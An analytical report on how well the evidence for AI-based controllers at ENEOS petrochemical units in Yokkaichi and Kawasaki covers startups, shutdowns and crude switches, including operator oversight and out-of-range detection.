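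*Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) describes a controller trained by trial and error on a simulator built from plant data. Engineers then checked its behaviour, and for six months operators reviewed its suggestions and typed the accepted ones in by hand. The test data were a past year of records from the real equipment. A year of records and six months of review test steady production well, but if a unit starts up every two years, a six-month review has only a 25% chance of including a startup.

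Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller ran the column for 35 days in early 2022 and then, after a maintenance shutdown, for about a year. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and steam use fell by 40% compared with manual control. A manager at ENEOS Materials told the 2026 Yokogawa conference that the controller had since run for more than four years "through regular shutdowns and maintenance" without model-related problems. By the rule of three, four years without such problems are compatible with a rate of up to 0.75 a year.

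"Through regular shutdowns" could mean that the controller shut the column down and started it up again, or only that someone switched the controller back on afterwards. The second reading is more likely, because the Liaison Council's guidelines list the project under steady operation, and plant staff in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describe a controller that works within 5% either side of the target level. An empty column at startup is far outside that band.

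Yokogawa's two accounts also differ on what happened after the 2022 shutdown. The press release lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after plant modifications, while the customer story reports that a new, more stable version started in April 2022. Both may be true if they describe different shutdowns. The difference matters for a management-of-change review because evidence that one model kept working after a modification does not apply to a retrained one.

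Operators phoned a manager several times during the 35 days to ask whether they should stop the controller, because it made valve moves they had not thought of. Presumably, the crew's recorded data contained no such moves and only the simulator supported them. The plant dealt with this by putting rule-based limits on the controller, keeping the existing alarms and interlocks, and letting operators switch it off.

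ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks run a different system at the Kawasaki refinery. It has controlled a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023, using 363 sensors for prediction, and the companies claim it steadies the unit when throughput changes (Preferred Networks, *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System*, 2023). Since January 2024 it has also run a crude distillation unit, monitoring 24 key variables and adjusting 13 valves at once. According to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024), it handles throughput changes and crude switches more stably than manual operation.

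| Unit | In use since | Conditions that the companies name |
|---|---|---|
| Butadiene column, Yokkaichi | 2022 | Steady production, with changes in weather and feed composition |
| Butadiene extraction, Kawasaki | 2023 | Production, with changes in throughput |
| Crude distillation, Kawasaki | 2024 | Production, with changes in throughput and crude switches |

In these accounts, no company claims that a controller handled a startup or an emergency. The only transient operation the companies name is the crude switch, which also has the most data, since a refinery that switches every three days records about 120 a year. Even so, coverage depends on which crudes the refinery buys. Twenty crudes allow 380 different switches, so many pairs will be new, and engineers would have to judge coverage by comparing properties such as density instead of crude names. Chiyoda, an engineering company, developed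 a crude-switching system that learned on a dynamic simulator and suggests settings to the operator, who makes the changes.

The ENEOS and Preferred Networks project also aimed for something close to an envelope test. According to the Liaison Council's summary, the system has to indicate whether the plant is inside or outside its trained range, with the message "this is an unknown field" when it is outside. The developers also wanted to limit how often the system wrongly reports that the plant is inside. The later announcements don't mention this function or give its error rate, which an engineer at another refinery would most need to know.

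Newer statements add little about regimes. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an undated company page, describes both Kawasaki systems as in regular operation. ENEOS Holdings' *The Future Pioneered by the ENEOS Group* (2026), a February 2026 interview, cites the crude unit as an achievement and describes plans for AI maintenance systems at nine refineries. It does not mention the rollout of the controller to other refineries, which the partners announced in 2024. Staff at Yokkaichi would like to try the controller on their polymerisation plant next, but expect that to be difficult.
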